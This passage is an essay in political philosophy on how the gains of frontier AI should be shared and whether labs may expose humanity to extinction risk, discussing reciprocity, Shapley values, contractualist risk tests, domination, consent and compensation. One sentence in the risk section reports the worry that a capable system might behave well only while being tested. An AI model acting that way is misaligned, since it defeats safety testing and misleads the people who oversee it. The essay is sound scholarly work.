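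The argument from present inputs concerns people whose work supports AI today. Miners dig the minerals that go into chips, teachers train future engineers, and taxpayers fund universities and electricity grids. Labs already pay for much of this through wages, purchases and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that everyone gets a fair return. A miner's wage may depend more on how few other jobs he can find than on what his minerals are worth. A lab might meet its obligation for inherited knowledge by funding schools and still owe the miner fairer compensation.

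Nozick's loudspeaker objection, that people owe nothing for benefits they never asked for, applies here too. The founders of a lab were born into a world that already had calculus, and the mathematicians who published it didn't ask for payment.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that labs actively use public knowledge to make money. This reply works for training data, as Rawls's condition of voluntary acceptance did, but less well for inherited science. A baker who does her accounts also actively uses arithmetic to make money, and few people think she owes the world a share of her bakery. One could say that she does owe a little, and that the debt grows with the value someone takes. But then labs owe more than bakers only because they earn more, and an ordinary tax on profits may already collect the debt.

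They also point out that Nozick was arguing about what others may force you to pay. You might owe something that nobody has a right to take from you. On this view the debt can survive Nozick's objection, but it is a weaker basis for policy, since it would support Anthropic's voluntary promise of 5 per cent better than a law forcing every lab to hand over half its shares.

### What the developers can claim

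Developers also have claims based on their contribution. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, but it also protects the material interests of the people who produce it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that those who contribute more may deserve more, and reject only the claim that developers may keep all the benefits.

Effort is the easiest of these claims to understand, but it justifies less than it seems to. Engineers at a lab work hard, and so do miners. Their effort may justify a good salary, but it doesn't justify paying a shareholder who did none of the work.

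The risk investors took can justify a large return. Suppose they put $10 billion into each of five labs and only one survives. The survivor has to return $50 billion for the investors as a group to break even, so a fivefold return that looks like a windfall may leave them with no overall profit. This argument justifies a return large enough to have made the investment worth the risk at the time. If the survivor returns $500 billion, the investors need another argument for keeping most of it.

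Invention might provide one, since nobody would have the product without it. But someone else would often have invented it. Palfijn's forceps show that the world would eventually have had the device without the Chamberlens, and DeepSeek came close to matching an OpenAI model four months after OpenAI previewed it. In such a case, the leading lab's contribution may be that people got the system four months earlier, which can be worth a great deal but less than the whole system. A lab can fairly answer that its rivals followed so quickly because it had shown them what was possible. Luck makes the claim even harder to assess. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention penicillin, which began with a stray Petri dish, and note that nobody can tell in advance which line of research will succeed.

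Exclusive rights to an invention put everyone else under a duty not to use it without permission, and it is hard to explain how one person's work could impose that duty on billions of people who never agreed to it. There may be good practical reasons for patents, such as encouraging research, but that reason supports patents only as far as they do encourage research.

### Shares that nobody can trace

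Suppose a model is worth 100 and needs both a lab's work and the public's writing. If either were missing, the model would be worth nothing, so each side can truthfully say that the whole 100 depends on it. The Shapley value gives them 50 each. But if we count the lab's engineers and its chip supplier as two parties, and neither can be replaced, each of the three gets about 33, so the public's share falls by about 17 even though its writing is as useful as before.

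Some contributions to AI can be traced. If a chatbot uses a newspaper article to answer a question, someone can identify the newspaper and estimate what the article added. Nobody can trace the contribution of Leibniz in this way, or that of a village teacher whose pupil's pupil now designs chips.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that, since people almost everywhere have contributed something and nobody can separate the contributions, the best practical way to reciprocate is to make sure that everyone benefits. The difficulty of separating contributions is a good reason not to calculate each person's share, but a weaker reason for treating everyone alike. We may know that a woman who spent years labelling data for a lab contributed more than a fisherman who has never been online, even if we can't put an exact figure on either contribution. They also concede that the argument may not cover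 everyone unless all of humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common, an idea they find in Thomas Paine and in Catholic teaching.

Even if everyone has a claim, each person's share may be small. If labs made $100 billion in profit and owed a tenth of it to the world for untraceable contributions, each person would get about $1.20. Labs can also say that they have already repaid much of the debt with free chatbots. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that wide access through the market can sometimes be enough, but it isn't enough for the two billion people who have no internet access. For the rest, the dispute is about how much a free chatbot is worth compared with what the labs took. The argument from contribution can't settle that dispute or guarantee anyone a living.

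### When labs no longer need most people

In the example of two labs and the public, everyone gained from a full agreement because the labs needed the public's electricity, hospital records and legal permission. Now suppose AI systems do almost all the work people used to do for pay. The labs generate their own electricity and data, and can move if a government refuses permission. The figures are again in billions of dollars a year.

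| Who cooperates | Original example | Labs no longer need the public |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A alone | 30 | 30 |
| Lab B alone | 20 | 20 |
| The public alone | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 60 | 110 |
| A and the public | 60 | 40 |
| B and the public | 40 | 30 |
| All three | 120 | 120 |

The public now adds exactly 10 to any group it joins, so its Shapley value is 10. Gauthier's rule gives the same result, because the public can claim only 120 − 110 = 10. The labs gain 110 − 30 − 20 = 60 by cooperating with each other and split it equally, so lab A gets 60 and lab B gets 50. In the original example, the total was also 120, but equal division gave the public 30.

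This result is acceptable under both mutual-advantage theory and strict reciprocity, even if people can't live on 10. Mutual-advantage theory allows it because the labs would do worse by giving the public anything more. Strict reciprocity allows it because people are owed only what they put in, and the public put in 10 and got 10 back.

The public may still have power after it stops being useful. If its government can tax the data centres or shut them down, the labs have to offer more than 10, and mutual-advantage theory allows for that. But this power lasts only while the government is willing and able to use it. People who expect to lose their bargaining power therefore have a reason to make a binding agreement while the labs still need them.

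One could also object to 10 as the baseline. Suppose people earned 25 before AI took over their work. They would still earn that without the labs, so on a literal reading of Gauthier's proviso the labs owe them 15. If the labs share that cost equally, they end up with 52.5 and 42.5, and the public with 25. But the same reading would require a good restaurant to compensate a bad one that it drives out of business. The cases may differ because the bad restaurant's cook can usually find another job, whereas in this example hardly any jobs are left.

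### How close this is

No country is near this point, and economists disagree about much smaller effects. Some of the clearest evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues took from the records of the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10 per cent in the least exposed ones. The relative gap was 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap for experienced workers, and they found the decline only where people use AI to automate work rather than to help someone do it.

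Other researchers doubt that AI is the main cause. Lambert and Schindler studied job postings and new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that remote work explains the fall in entry-level jobs better than AI does. Training beginners costs more when their colleagues are at home. But the jobs people can do remotely are often ones AI can do too (the correlation is 0.7), so the two effects are hard to separate. The European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attribute most of young people's difficulties to a slower economy and a mismatch between their skills and the available jobs.

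*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) finds the same disagreement across the research. It cites Fairlie and Wu, as well as the OECD, who found no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment since chatbots arrived. But it also cites Ando and colleagues, who found that online job advertisements for more exposed occupations fell relative to others across 110 economies after the release of ChatGPT.

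So AI may already be closing off some entry-level jobs, but these studies don't show that it is making human labour unnecessary. They also can't rule out that more capable systems will make it so.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a model by Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power expands. Pay doesn't have to fall for this to happen. If total wages stay at 60 while output grows from 100 to 6,000, labour's share drops from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. Under strict reciprocity, workers in that economy would have no claim to any of the growth.

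Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI replaces human labour completely and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. He assumes that control depends on how rich a household is when this happens, and he varies how strongly. A household's share of AI labour is proportional to its wealth raised to a power λ:

- If λ is 1, a household with 100 times another's wealth gets 100 times as much AI labour.
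- If λ is 2, it gets 10,000 times as much.
- If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one an AI worker that earned exactly what its members used to earn.

Maresca assumes this rule, so his model is not evidence that the rich will end up with control. It does show that people can stop being needed as workers without becoming poor, as long as they own some of what replaces them.

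### Whether people have to contribute

Allen Buchanan objected to making people's claims depend on their usefulness. He thought their claims should depend instead on the people themselves, including their needs. He also argued that who can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. A strong man who can't read is a valuable worker on a farm without machines but may be unemployable in an office. This applies directly to labs that try to build systems to replace workers, because if claims depended on usefulness, a lab could cancel what it owed people by making them useless.

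In a related criticism, Nussbaum (2004) argues in *Beyond the social contract* that theories based on mutual advantage among rough equals leave people with severe cognitive disabilities at the margins, because they count "fully cooperating" members of society first. Her alternative, the capabilities approach, starts from what people are able to do and be, such as living in good health, and treats human dignity as independent of productivity. On her view, the public's 10 is unjust if people can't live decently on it, whatever they have contributed. The approach is better at setting such a minimum than at dividing what is left once everyone has reached it.

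Philosophers have discussed the claims of people who contribute nothing mainly in connection with disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013, revised 2026) notes that the problems disability raises for theories of justice are rarely unique to disability. If AI did most of the work, nearly everyone would have nothing to contribute.

Defenders of reciprocity can reply that past contributions should count too, since the labs can make 110 without the public today only because they trained their systems on the public's work. This is a fair point, but the labs could eventually pay off this debt. If they owed 200 for past work and paid 20 a year without interest, they would be clear after ten years, and people would still need an income in the eleventh. Someone who had never been able to contribute would never have had a claim.

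The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead asked how much insurance people would buy if they all had equal means and faced the same risk of disability. The state can then tax and compensate people as if they had bought it. The same reasoning can be applied to losing work to AI. Suppose that in a group of ten, two people will own AI and receive an income of 50 each, the other eight will receive nothing, and nobody knows in advance who the owners will be. Most people would want insurance. A policy that paid 9 to each of the other eight would cost the two owners 36 each and leave them with 14 each. The owners have to contribute, because a scheme funded from wages would run out of money just when people needed it. The weakness of this approach is that the policy is hypothetical, so an owner can ask why she should pay the premium, and any estimate of how much cover people would have chosen is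 partly a guess.

Jonathan Quong, another political philosopher, defends a theory like Rawls's by adding a duty to help people in distress, which the state may enforce. This duty prevents the worst outcome but may not achieve much more. If the public needs 15 for a decent life, the labs must hand over 5 and may keep 105.

Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, thinks that insurance and aid will both look like afterthoughts as long as the basic theory covers only people who contribute. He proposes to change what reciprocity requires, because in his view the point of sharing fairly is that people recognise each other as equals. Someone who could do her part but refuses isn't treating others as equals, whereas a severely disabled person who can't do it shows no such disrespect. Reciprocity should therefore limit the claims of people who are unwilling to contribute, but not of those who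 are unable. A translator who has lost her work to AI and would gladly take another job keeps her full claim to a fair share. If the three parties were three willing people, each would get 40, as under the difference principle with a fixed total. On this account, a lab that can afford to share but won't is the party failing to reciprocate.

This is the most convincing of the replies, but willingness is hard to judge when there is no work to do. Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds. His remark makes sense if others have to work harder because of the surfers. If machines do the work, nobody has to work harder because of them, and an official who wanted proof of willingness could only make people apply for jobs that don't exist. A more sensible test would count obeying fair laws, raising children and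 caring for the sick as doing one's part. Lister also holds that people have duties to share only where institutions can assure them that others will do the same, so his account doesn't automatically cover people in other countries.

### Arguments that need no contribution

Three of the other arguments in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* apply to people who have never contributed anything, in any country.

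Everyone has a human right to enough food, health care, education and shelter. If a technology is the only or best available way to secure such a right, the people who control it may have a duty to provide it. Governments have this duty first, but it can pass to others who are able to help when governments fail. A village that floods every year would have a strong claim to an AI system's flood warnings, but not to an image generator. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that AI is not yet necessary for most rights, and that the claim ends once people's basic needs are met. One person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day and is still far from having those needs met.

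The principle of beneficence holds that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. It covers any benefit, including those that go far beyond basic needs. Frontier AI is very expensive to build, so the sacrifice may not be small. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should compare the expense with the good the technology does. But by that measure almost any sacrifice is small if enough people gain, and the argument becomes nearly as demanding as the consequentialism they wanted to avoid. The argument is more persuasive for a model that already exists, because letting one more clinic use it takes only some computing time.

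**Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country. Since nobody chooses where to be born, many people think this is unfair and that those who were luckier should help to correct it. The argument doesn't depend on who caused the inequality, and it still applies when nobody is destitute. Critics such as Nozick can agree that the child is unlucky but deny that anyone who hasn't wronged her owes her anything. Sharing AI also may not be the right remedy. In its favour, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that access to major technologies has shaped which countries became rich, and that large transfers of money aren't happening anyway. A lab that accepts the duty should still check whether spending its money on vaccines would save more children.

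In the example, the argument from human rights would justify raising the public's share from 10 to whatever a decent life costs. The arguments from beneficence and luck of birth support going further, but neither determines how far.

### Children, future people and AI systems

Young children haven't contributed anything yet. Rawls based their claim to justice on their capacity to become people who understand justice and pursue lives of their own. He treated this capacity as sufficient for a claim to justice but not necessary, so people who will never develop it may still have one.

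People who aren't born yet can't bargain with anyone alive or do anything for them. But the inheritance argument supports their claim well, since people can repay what they received from earlier generations by passing it on. The form of payment matters, because if every living person received $170 from the sale of half of Anthropic and OpenAI, a child born the following year would get nothing.

AI systems might one day have claims of their own. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) base this possibility on Rawls's later work, in which people are free and equal citizens because they have two moral powers. They can understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feelings, so a system with no conscious experience could in principle be a person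 with a claim to a fair share. They don't think today's systems have these powers, and expect future systems to acquire them only if somebody designs them that way.

Suppose such a system had followed fair rules and helped to produce the surplus. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the possibility that it feels nothing wouldn't justify people in taking everything it produced. Its claim wouldn't strictly depend on its work, because Rawls separated a citizen's share from her output, but they think the work makes it even harder to justify giving it nothing.

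Many people will find it perverse to pay a machine that can't suffer while children go hungry. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that Rawls's shares are means for pursuing one's aims, and that a system devoted to science could use money to buy computing time. That explains what the system would do with a share, but not why its aims should compete with a child's need for food. They accept that artificial persons would have different claims from human ones and that existing principles of justice wouldn't fit them. They leave open whether a system that could copy itself a thousand times would have one claim or a thousand.

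The possibility is awkward for labs that defend their profits as a reward for contribution, because the owners could not claim the 110 as payment for their own labour if AI systems did nearly all the work behind it. The owners can still ask for a return on the money they risked while the systems are tools. But if the systems were persons, owners who kept everything the systems earned would need a justification that nobody would accept for human workers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore want society to consider whether anyone should create such persons.

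## Deciding whether people may be exposed to the risk

A share of a lab's profits is worth nothing to someone the lab's system has killed, so anyone who divides the gains from frontier AI also has to decide whether a lab may put people in danger at all.

Suppose a lab wants to train a system that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If that doesn't happen, the system will speed up medical research and make the lab rich. The table lists tests that the lab might have to pass. They all concern risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

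| Test | What the lab would have to show |
|---|---|
| Prospects beforehand (ex ante contractualism) | Nobody's prospects suffer more from going ahead than somebody else's would from holding back |
| Complaints afterwards (ex post contractualism) | Whoever ends up harmed will have no stronger complaint than the people who would lose out if the lab held back |
| Mutual risk | The people in danger put the lab in similar danger |
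| A fair system of risks | The danger belongs to a system of risk-taking that benefits everyone it endangers |
| No domination | Somebody else can check the lab's decision and stop it |
| Consent | The people in danger, or their legitimate representatives, have agreed |
| Shared reward | The people in danger get a share of the gains that matches their risk |

### How large the risk is

There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability that AI will destroy humanity, so people rely on judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among forecasters with outstanding records and 3 per cent among AI specialists. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question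 was about AI in general, but 10 per cent when it mentioned people's inability to control AI. Catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than catastrophe from AI in general, so the wording probably affected the answers. Both sets of estimates predate most of today's systems.

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, judges the current risk to be well above 10 per cent, though this is one person's opinion. He argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. He doubts that their safety tests can show this, because no finite number of tests covers everything users will try, and a capable system might behave well only while people are testing it.

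People who agreed on the probability could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. If each release were allowed a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent, so any limit has to cover all labs and all their releases together. By that standard, a 1 per cent risk from one system is already very high, since the tournament's estimates covered all AI for the rest of the century.

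### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterwards

Scanlon's test compares people's complaints one by one, but his followers disagree about how to measure a complaint about a risk. Ex ante contractualists judge each person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a 1 per cent chance of death gives someone a complaint one hundredth as strong as certain death would. Ex post contractualists count the full complaint of whoever will end up harmed, even if nobody knows yet who that will be.

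The two views disagree about a case that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, takes from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.

Suppose that a healthy life scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each child's expected score is 8 with vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with vaccine 2, so ex ante contractualists choose vaccine 2. But about 1,000 children will die if vaccine 2 is used, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists choose vaccine 1.

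Frick supports the ex ante answer by considering one child at a time. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. We could tell the parents of a child who died that we had done what was best for her, given what we knew.

Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it because of what it implies in another case. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the others. We have to let him either kill the person in the weak box or disfigure the other 25, which would reduce each one's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, we should save her on both views. But if the glass is opaque, each hostage's expected wellbeing is 10 × 25/26 ≈ 9.62 if one of them dies, and (25 × 9.5 + 10)/26 ≈ 9.52 if 25 are disfigured. The ex ante view now implies that we should let someone die, although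 the only difference is that we can't see who is in the weak box.

AI labs often face opaque-box cases. A new chatbot might encourage a few users in a mental-health crisis to harm themselves, without anyone knowing before the release which users these will be. Each person's risk is tiny, so the lab can defend the release on the ex ante view. It might lose that defence if it found out who was vulnerable, which gives it a reason not to look. Frick's version limits this excuse, because he defends acting in ignorance when finding out would be too great a burden. If the lab could identify the vulnerable users with little burden, it would have to do so.

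### Fried's charge and a reply

The legal scholar Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists can't handle risk from either an ex ante or an ex post point of view. Contractualism is supposed to prevent many small benefits from outweighing one person's serious harm. But if everyone has similar risks and benefits beforehand, each person will prefer the rule with the best expected result for herself, which is roughly the rule with the highest total. Ex ante contractualists therefore end up adding benefits together. Almost any useful activity, such as building bridges, will eventually kill somebody, and on the ex post view that person could reject the rule that allowed it. Fried concludes that society can only regulate risk by making the trade-offs that contractualists want to avoid.

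Her argument against the ex ante view depends on risks and benefits being spread fairly evenly. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, replies that they often aren't. If a factory gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, we should expect two deaths. Nobody has much reason to object if everyone's expected benefit outweighs their risk. But Morgan-Knapp thinks he would lose from fracking, because his land is too small for gas companies to pay him for it and he would still be exposed to the danger. He could reasonably object even if the total benefit was larger than the total harm. On this version of contractualism, governments should allow a risky activity only in a form that leaves nobody worse off in expectation.

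Fried regards such uneven cases as exceptions when the danger is physical injury. They look much more common with frontier AI. An investor in Anthropic and a farmer with no internet access face the same 1 per cent chance of extinction, but only the investor can expect a large gain. To justify the risk to the farmer, the lab in the example has to show that he will benefit enough, not only that the world as a whole will probably be richer.

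But almost every industry leaves somebody worse off in expectation. Morgan-Knapp accepts that banning them all would go too far, and that he would be better off with fracking than with no large-scale energy extraction.

### Whether compensation makes the risk acceptable

Compensation offers a way to allow useful activities without abandoning the people they injure. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He and ten million other people each have a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from an aircraft during their lives. Jeb loses an arm. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, and that there are two ways to arrange payment:

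- Everyone under a flight path gets $0.50, and the injured get nothing more.
- Only the injured get money, and each of them receives $500,000.

The expected payment is $0.50 per person under both arrangements, so someone who doesn't mind gambling has no reason to prefer the second beforehand. If the first paid $1 per person, she would prefer the first. But it seems callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his dollar. Ex ante contractualists can say that others still have a duty to help him. Endörfer replies that if this duty only covers an ambulance, it leaves Jeb far worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the full $500,000, ex post contractualists could accept air travel on the same terms, and their view would no longer look too strict.

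Endörfer therefore prefers the ex post view combined with full compensation. He doesn't think paying compensation makes every harm permissible. People may not shoot strangers in the leg and then pay them, because that treats the strangers with contempt. Death also can't be compensated. Ambulances may still speed if this saves more people than it kills, since the harms on both sides are equally serious. But if flights over houses will kill people on the ground merely for passengers' convenience, he thinks airlines should probably fly elsewhere.

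The ex post view applies easily to the ordinary dangers of AI. If 1.2 billion people use a chatbot and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of dying because of its advice, we should expect 12 deaths. The lab would need to show that releasing the chatbot prevents at least as many deaths, or change the chatbot until the lab no longer expects anyone to die.

Extinction is different because everyone's risk depends on the same event. With vaccine 2, the children's risks are independent, so some child will almost certainly die. With the example lab's system, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to discount a complaint when it isn't nearly certain that anyone will suffer the harm. They could therefore be more lenient about a 1 per cent chance of extinction than about a chatbot that will almost certainly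 kill a dozen people.

Contractualists can close this gap because they judge general rules. If a rule let labs train any system with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, one of those systems would probably do so eventually. After 300 such systems, the chance would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A lab can't defend itself by asking people to consider only its own system, because other labs could make the same request.

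The ex ante view also gives surprisingly little weight to small risks of extinction. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a paper by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that a person's claim to protection from a tiny risk of extinction is weak, and that other people's equally weak claims don't add to it. An extinction risk of one in a million means about 8,200 expected deaths, but each person can complain only about a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The paper compares charitable projects, and people may have a stronger claim not to be endangered by a lab than to be rescued by a charity. Even so, a regulator who cares about the 8,200 expected deaths can't rely only on each person's separate complaint.

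Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live with. That seems sensible for AI, since a lab should be able to justify itself both to a user it injures and to a farmer who spends his life in danger but is never hurt.

### Mutual and one-sided risks

Drivers on the same road put each other in roughly equal danger, but a pilot flying over a farm endangers a farmer who can't endanger him in return. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that this difference should decide who has to compensate whom. In his view, a person who injures someone through a one-sided risk should pay for the injury unless he has a good excuse. Fletcher thought this rule protected individuals better than judging whether an activity was reasonable by its total harms and benefits.

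He was discussing compensation, but the same comparison can help decide who may create a danger in the first place. Two labs that race to release untested systems endanger each other, so neither has much of a complaint against the other. The farmer has a complaint against both, because nothing he does puts the labs in comparable danger.

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2014) finds no convincing moral reason to give one-sidedness this much weight. He thinks how far each party could have avoided the risk and who gets the benefits matter more. This makes little difference to the farmer's complaint, since the lab could have chosen not to train the system, he can't escape the risk, and most of the benefits go to others. A ChatGPT subscriber has a weaker complaint on Slavny's view because she shares the benefits, although she can't avoid a global catastrophe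 by cancelling her subscription.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looks at the whole system of risks people live under. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which a fair system of risk-taking can override. In the version that Morgan-Knapp quotes, from 2013, a person's exposure is acceptable if it meets these conditions:

1. It belongs to a social practice of risk-taking that persistently seeks justice and works to her advantage, and she accepts the practice by using its advantages.
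2. She has as much influence over her exposure as everyone in a similar position can have without losing the benefits that justify it.

Road traffic could meet these conditions in a town where everyone uses the roads and can vote on speed limits. The example lab would not meet the first condition for the farmer, who gets no advantage, or the second for almost everyone. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has almost no influence over which systems OpenAI trains next, although a regulator could give her some while letting her keep using ChatGPT.

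Hansson's test improves on giving everyone a veto, but it is vague. Morgan-Knapp points out that it doesn't specify how much concern for justice is enough, or who has to show it. The result also depends on how broadly we define the practice. If we define it as "technology", nearly everyone has benefited, and a lab could cite vaccines and electric light to justify a reckless training run. We should define the practice narrowly enough to check whether people could keep most of the advantages without the dangerous part.

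### Who gets to decide

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One father, whose son had nearly been hit, said he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that such residents have a complaint even if no car ever hits them, because the company had power over their safety and they could do little to resist or contest how it used that power.

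The complaint is about domination, an idea from republican political theory. A slave with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a lab could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to one in a billion and still dominate people if it alone decided what risk they should face. Giving people shares in its profits wouldn't change this. To be protected from domination, they would need a regulator that could inspect the system and stop the training run, and some way to challenge the regulator.

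The idea of domination is more useful for working out who should decide whether to allow a risk than for working out what they should decide. If an elected government examined a reckless project, approved it and remained answerable to its voters throughout, the lab would no longer dominate those voters, but its project could still kill them.

One might also require the consent of the people in danger. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing a passenger and her family. The passenger refuses. Häggström wrote this just before OpenAI released GPT-5. He observes that the driver at least asks, whereas Altman had asked few people, if any, for permission to risk their lives. No catastrophe followed the release, but this is little evidence that the risk was acceptable, since a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of disaster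 usually turns out well.

In medicine, informed consent means a patient can refuse. If each person in the world could refuse a new technology, one person could stop any large project. Hansson thinks anything less than a right to opt out isn't informed consent. Häggström agrees that the medical idea doesn't fit decisions about such technologies, and wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

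A vote by Americans would be a large improvement on a decision by a lab's directors, but it would exclude most of the people in danger, because Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. A majority may also accept a risk because it expects to receive most of the benefits. Democratic consent therefore works best together with a limit on how badly off the vote may leave the minority.

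### Whether a share of the reward can pay for the risk

Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue that people who share the risk of advanced AI should share the reward. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, she will bear part of the danger without having joined the project or agreed to it. They argue that fairness therefore requires giving her a corresponding share of the benefits if things go well. They think payment for the risk itself is especially important when nobody could fully compensate the victims afterwards, because the victims would be dead or the company would have too little money.

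This resembles the $0.50 that seemed callous in Jeb's case. But Jeb could have been paid after his accident. Nobody could pay the girl after extinction, so the only compensation available to her is payment in advance or a promised share if humanity survives.

The argument shows that a lab that endangers the girl owes her something, but not that the lab may endanger her as long as it pays. If the taxi driver gave each passenger $100 and then jumped the bridge without asking, he would still have done wrong. A share of the profits could improve the girl's prospects enough to meet the ex ante test and would help with Hansson's first condition, but it wouldn't give her any influence over the lab.

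One can estimate how large a matching share would have to be. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people want for accepting a small risk of death. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. American regulators use figures of roughly this size. At $10 million, the price of a 1 per cent risk is

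0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person,

and for 8.2 billion people it is $820 trillion. The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so the bill is nearly seven years of world output.

| Chance of death | Price per person | Total for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 | $82 billion |
| 0.38 per cent | $38,000 | $312 trillion |
| 1 per cent | $100,000 | $820 trillion |
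| 5 per cent | $500,000 | $4,100 trillion |

The 5 per cent of its shares that Anthropic has promised was worth about $80 billion at the November valuation, or roughly $10 for each person in the world. By this method, that would compensate each person for a risk of about one in a million. Half of all shares in Anthropic and OpenAI would compensate for a risk of about 17 in a million. If the labs' systems carry anything like the risks in the surveys, the labs' current value is far too small to compensate everyone, however it is divided.

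The $820 trillion figure is still doubtful as a price. It comes from people's choices about small risks, and someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may refuse $100,000 for a 1 in 100 chance. Hardly anyone would accept $10 million for certain death, because the money would be no use to them. Workers who take dangerous jobs also agree to the risk, at least formally, and expect their families and everyone else to carry on if they die, whereas extinction would kill their families too.

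Another problem is that poor people often accept less money for the same danger because they need it more. If we used local prices, it would cost less to endanger the girl in Azerbaijan than a child in California, which is hard to defend. If we used the American figure everywhere, the total would be more than anyone could pay, and handing out that much money wouldn't create seven years' worth of extra food and houses.

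Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider a future in which world output reaches $6,000 trillion, about 50 times today's. The bill would then be roughly a seventh of one year's output. They calculate that 5 per cent of that output would be enough to guarantee everyone $40,000 a year. If the girl survived, she would be far better off than she is now. But people usually want more money for risking their lives as they get richer, and a promise to pay her from an economy that doesn't exist yet is worth less than payment today. The calculation is more useful for showing that an offer is too small than for showing that a large one makes the risk acceptable.

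### Delay also costs lives

The lab can reasonably reply to all these tests that people will die if it waits. About 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths by finding new treatments. A patient who dies a year before a cure arrives loses as much as someone killed in an accident.

Suppose the system would prevent one death in ten. A year's delay would then cost 6 million lives. It would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

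6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

Even if the system could prevent every death, reducing the risk by about 0.7 percentage points would be enough to justify a year's delay. On these assumptions, the example lab should wait a year if that would eliminate its 1 per cent risk. But if a year of extra testing would only reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, waiting would save 820,000 expected lives and lose 6 million. The result depends on how the year is used, and nobody knows how much safer another year of research would make an advanced system. If a rival went ahead with an equally dangerous system, the delay might achieve nothing.

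This calculation adds up lives, which contractualists try to avoid. If we compare people one at a time, the argument for going ahead can become even stronger. Suppose a woman with a fatal illness has a 20 per cent chance of being saved if the lab proceeds now and none if it waits. She loses far more from a delay than a healthy person does from a 1 per cent risk of extinction, so on a strict ex ante view her complaint prevails. It would prevail even if she were the only patient and the lab were risking 8.2 billion lives to help her. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason not to use the ex ante test alone.

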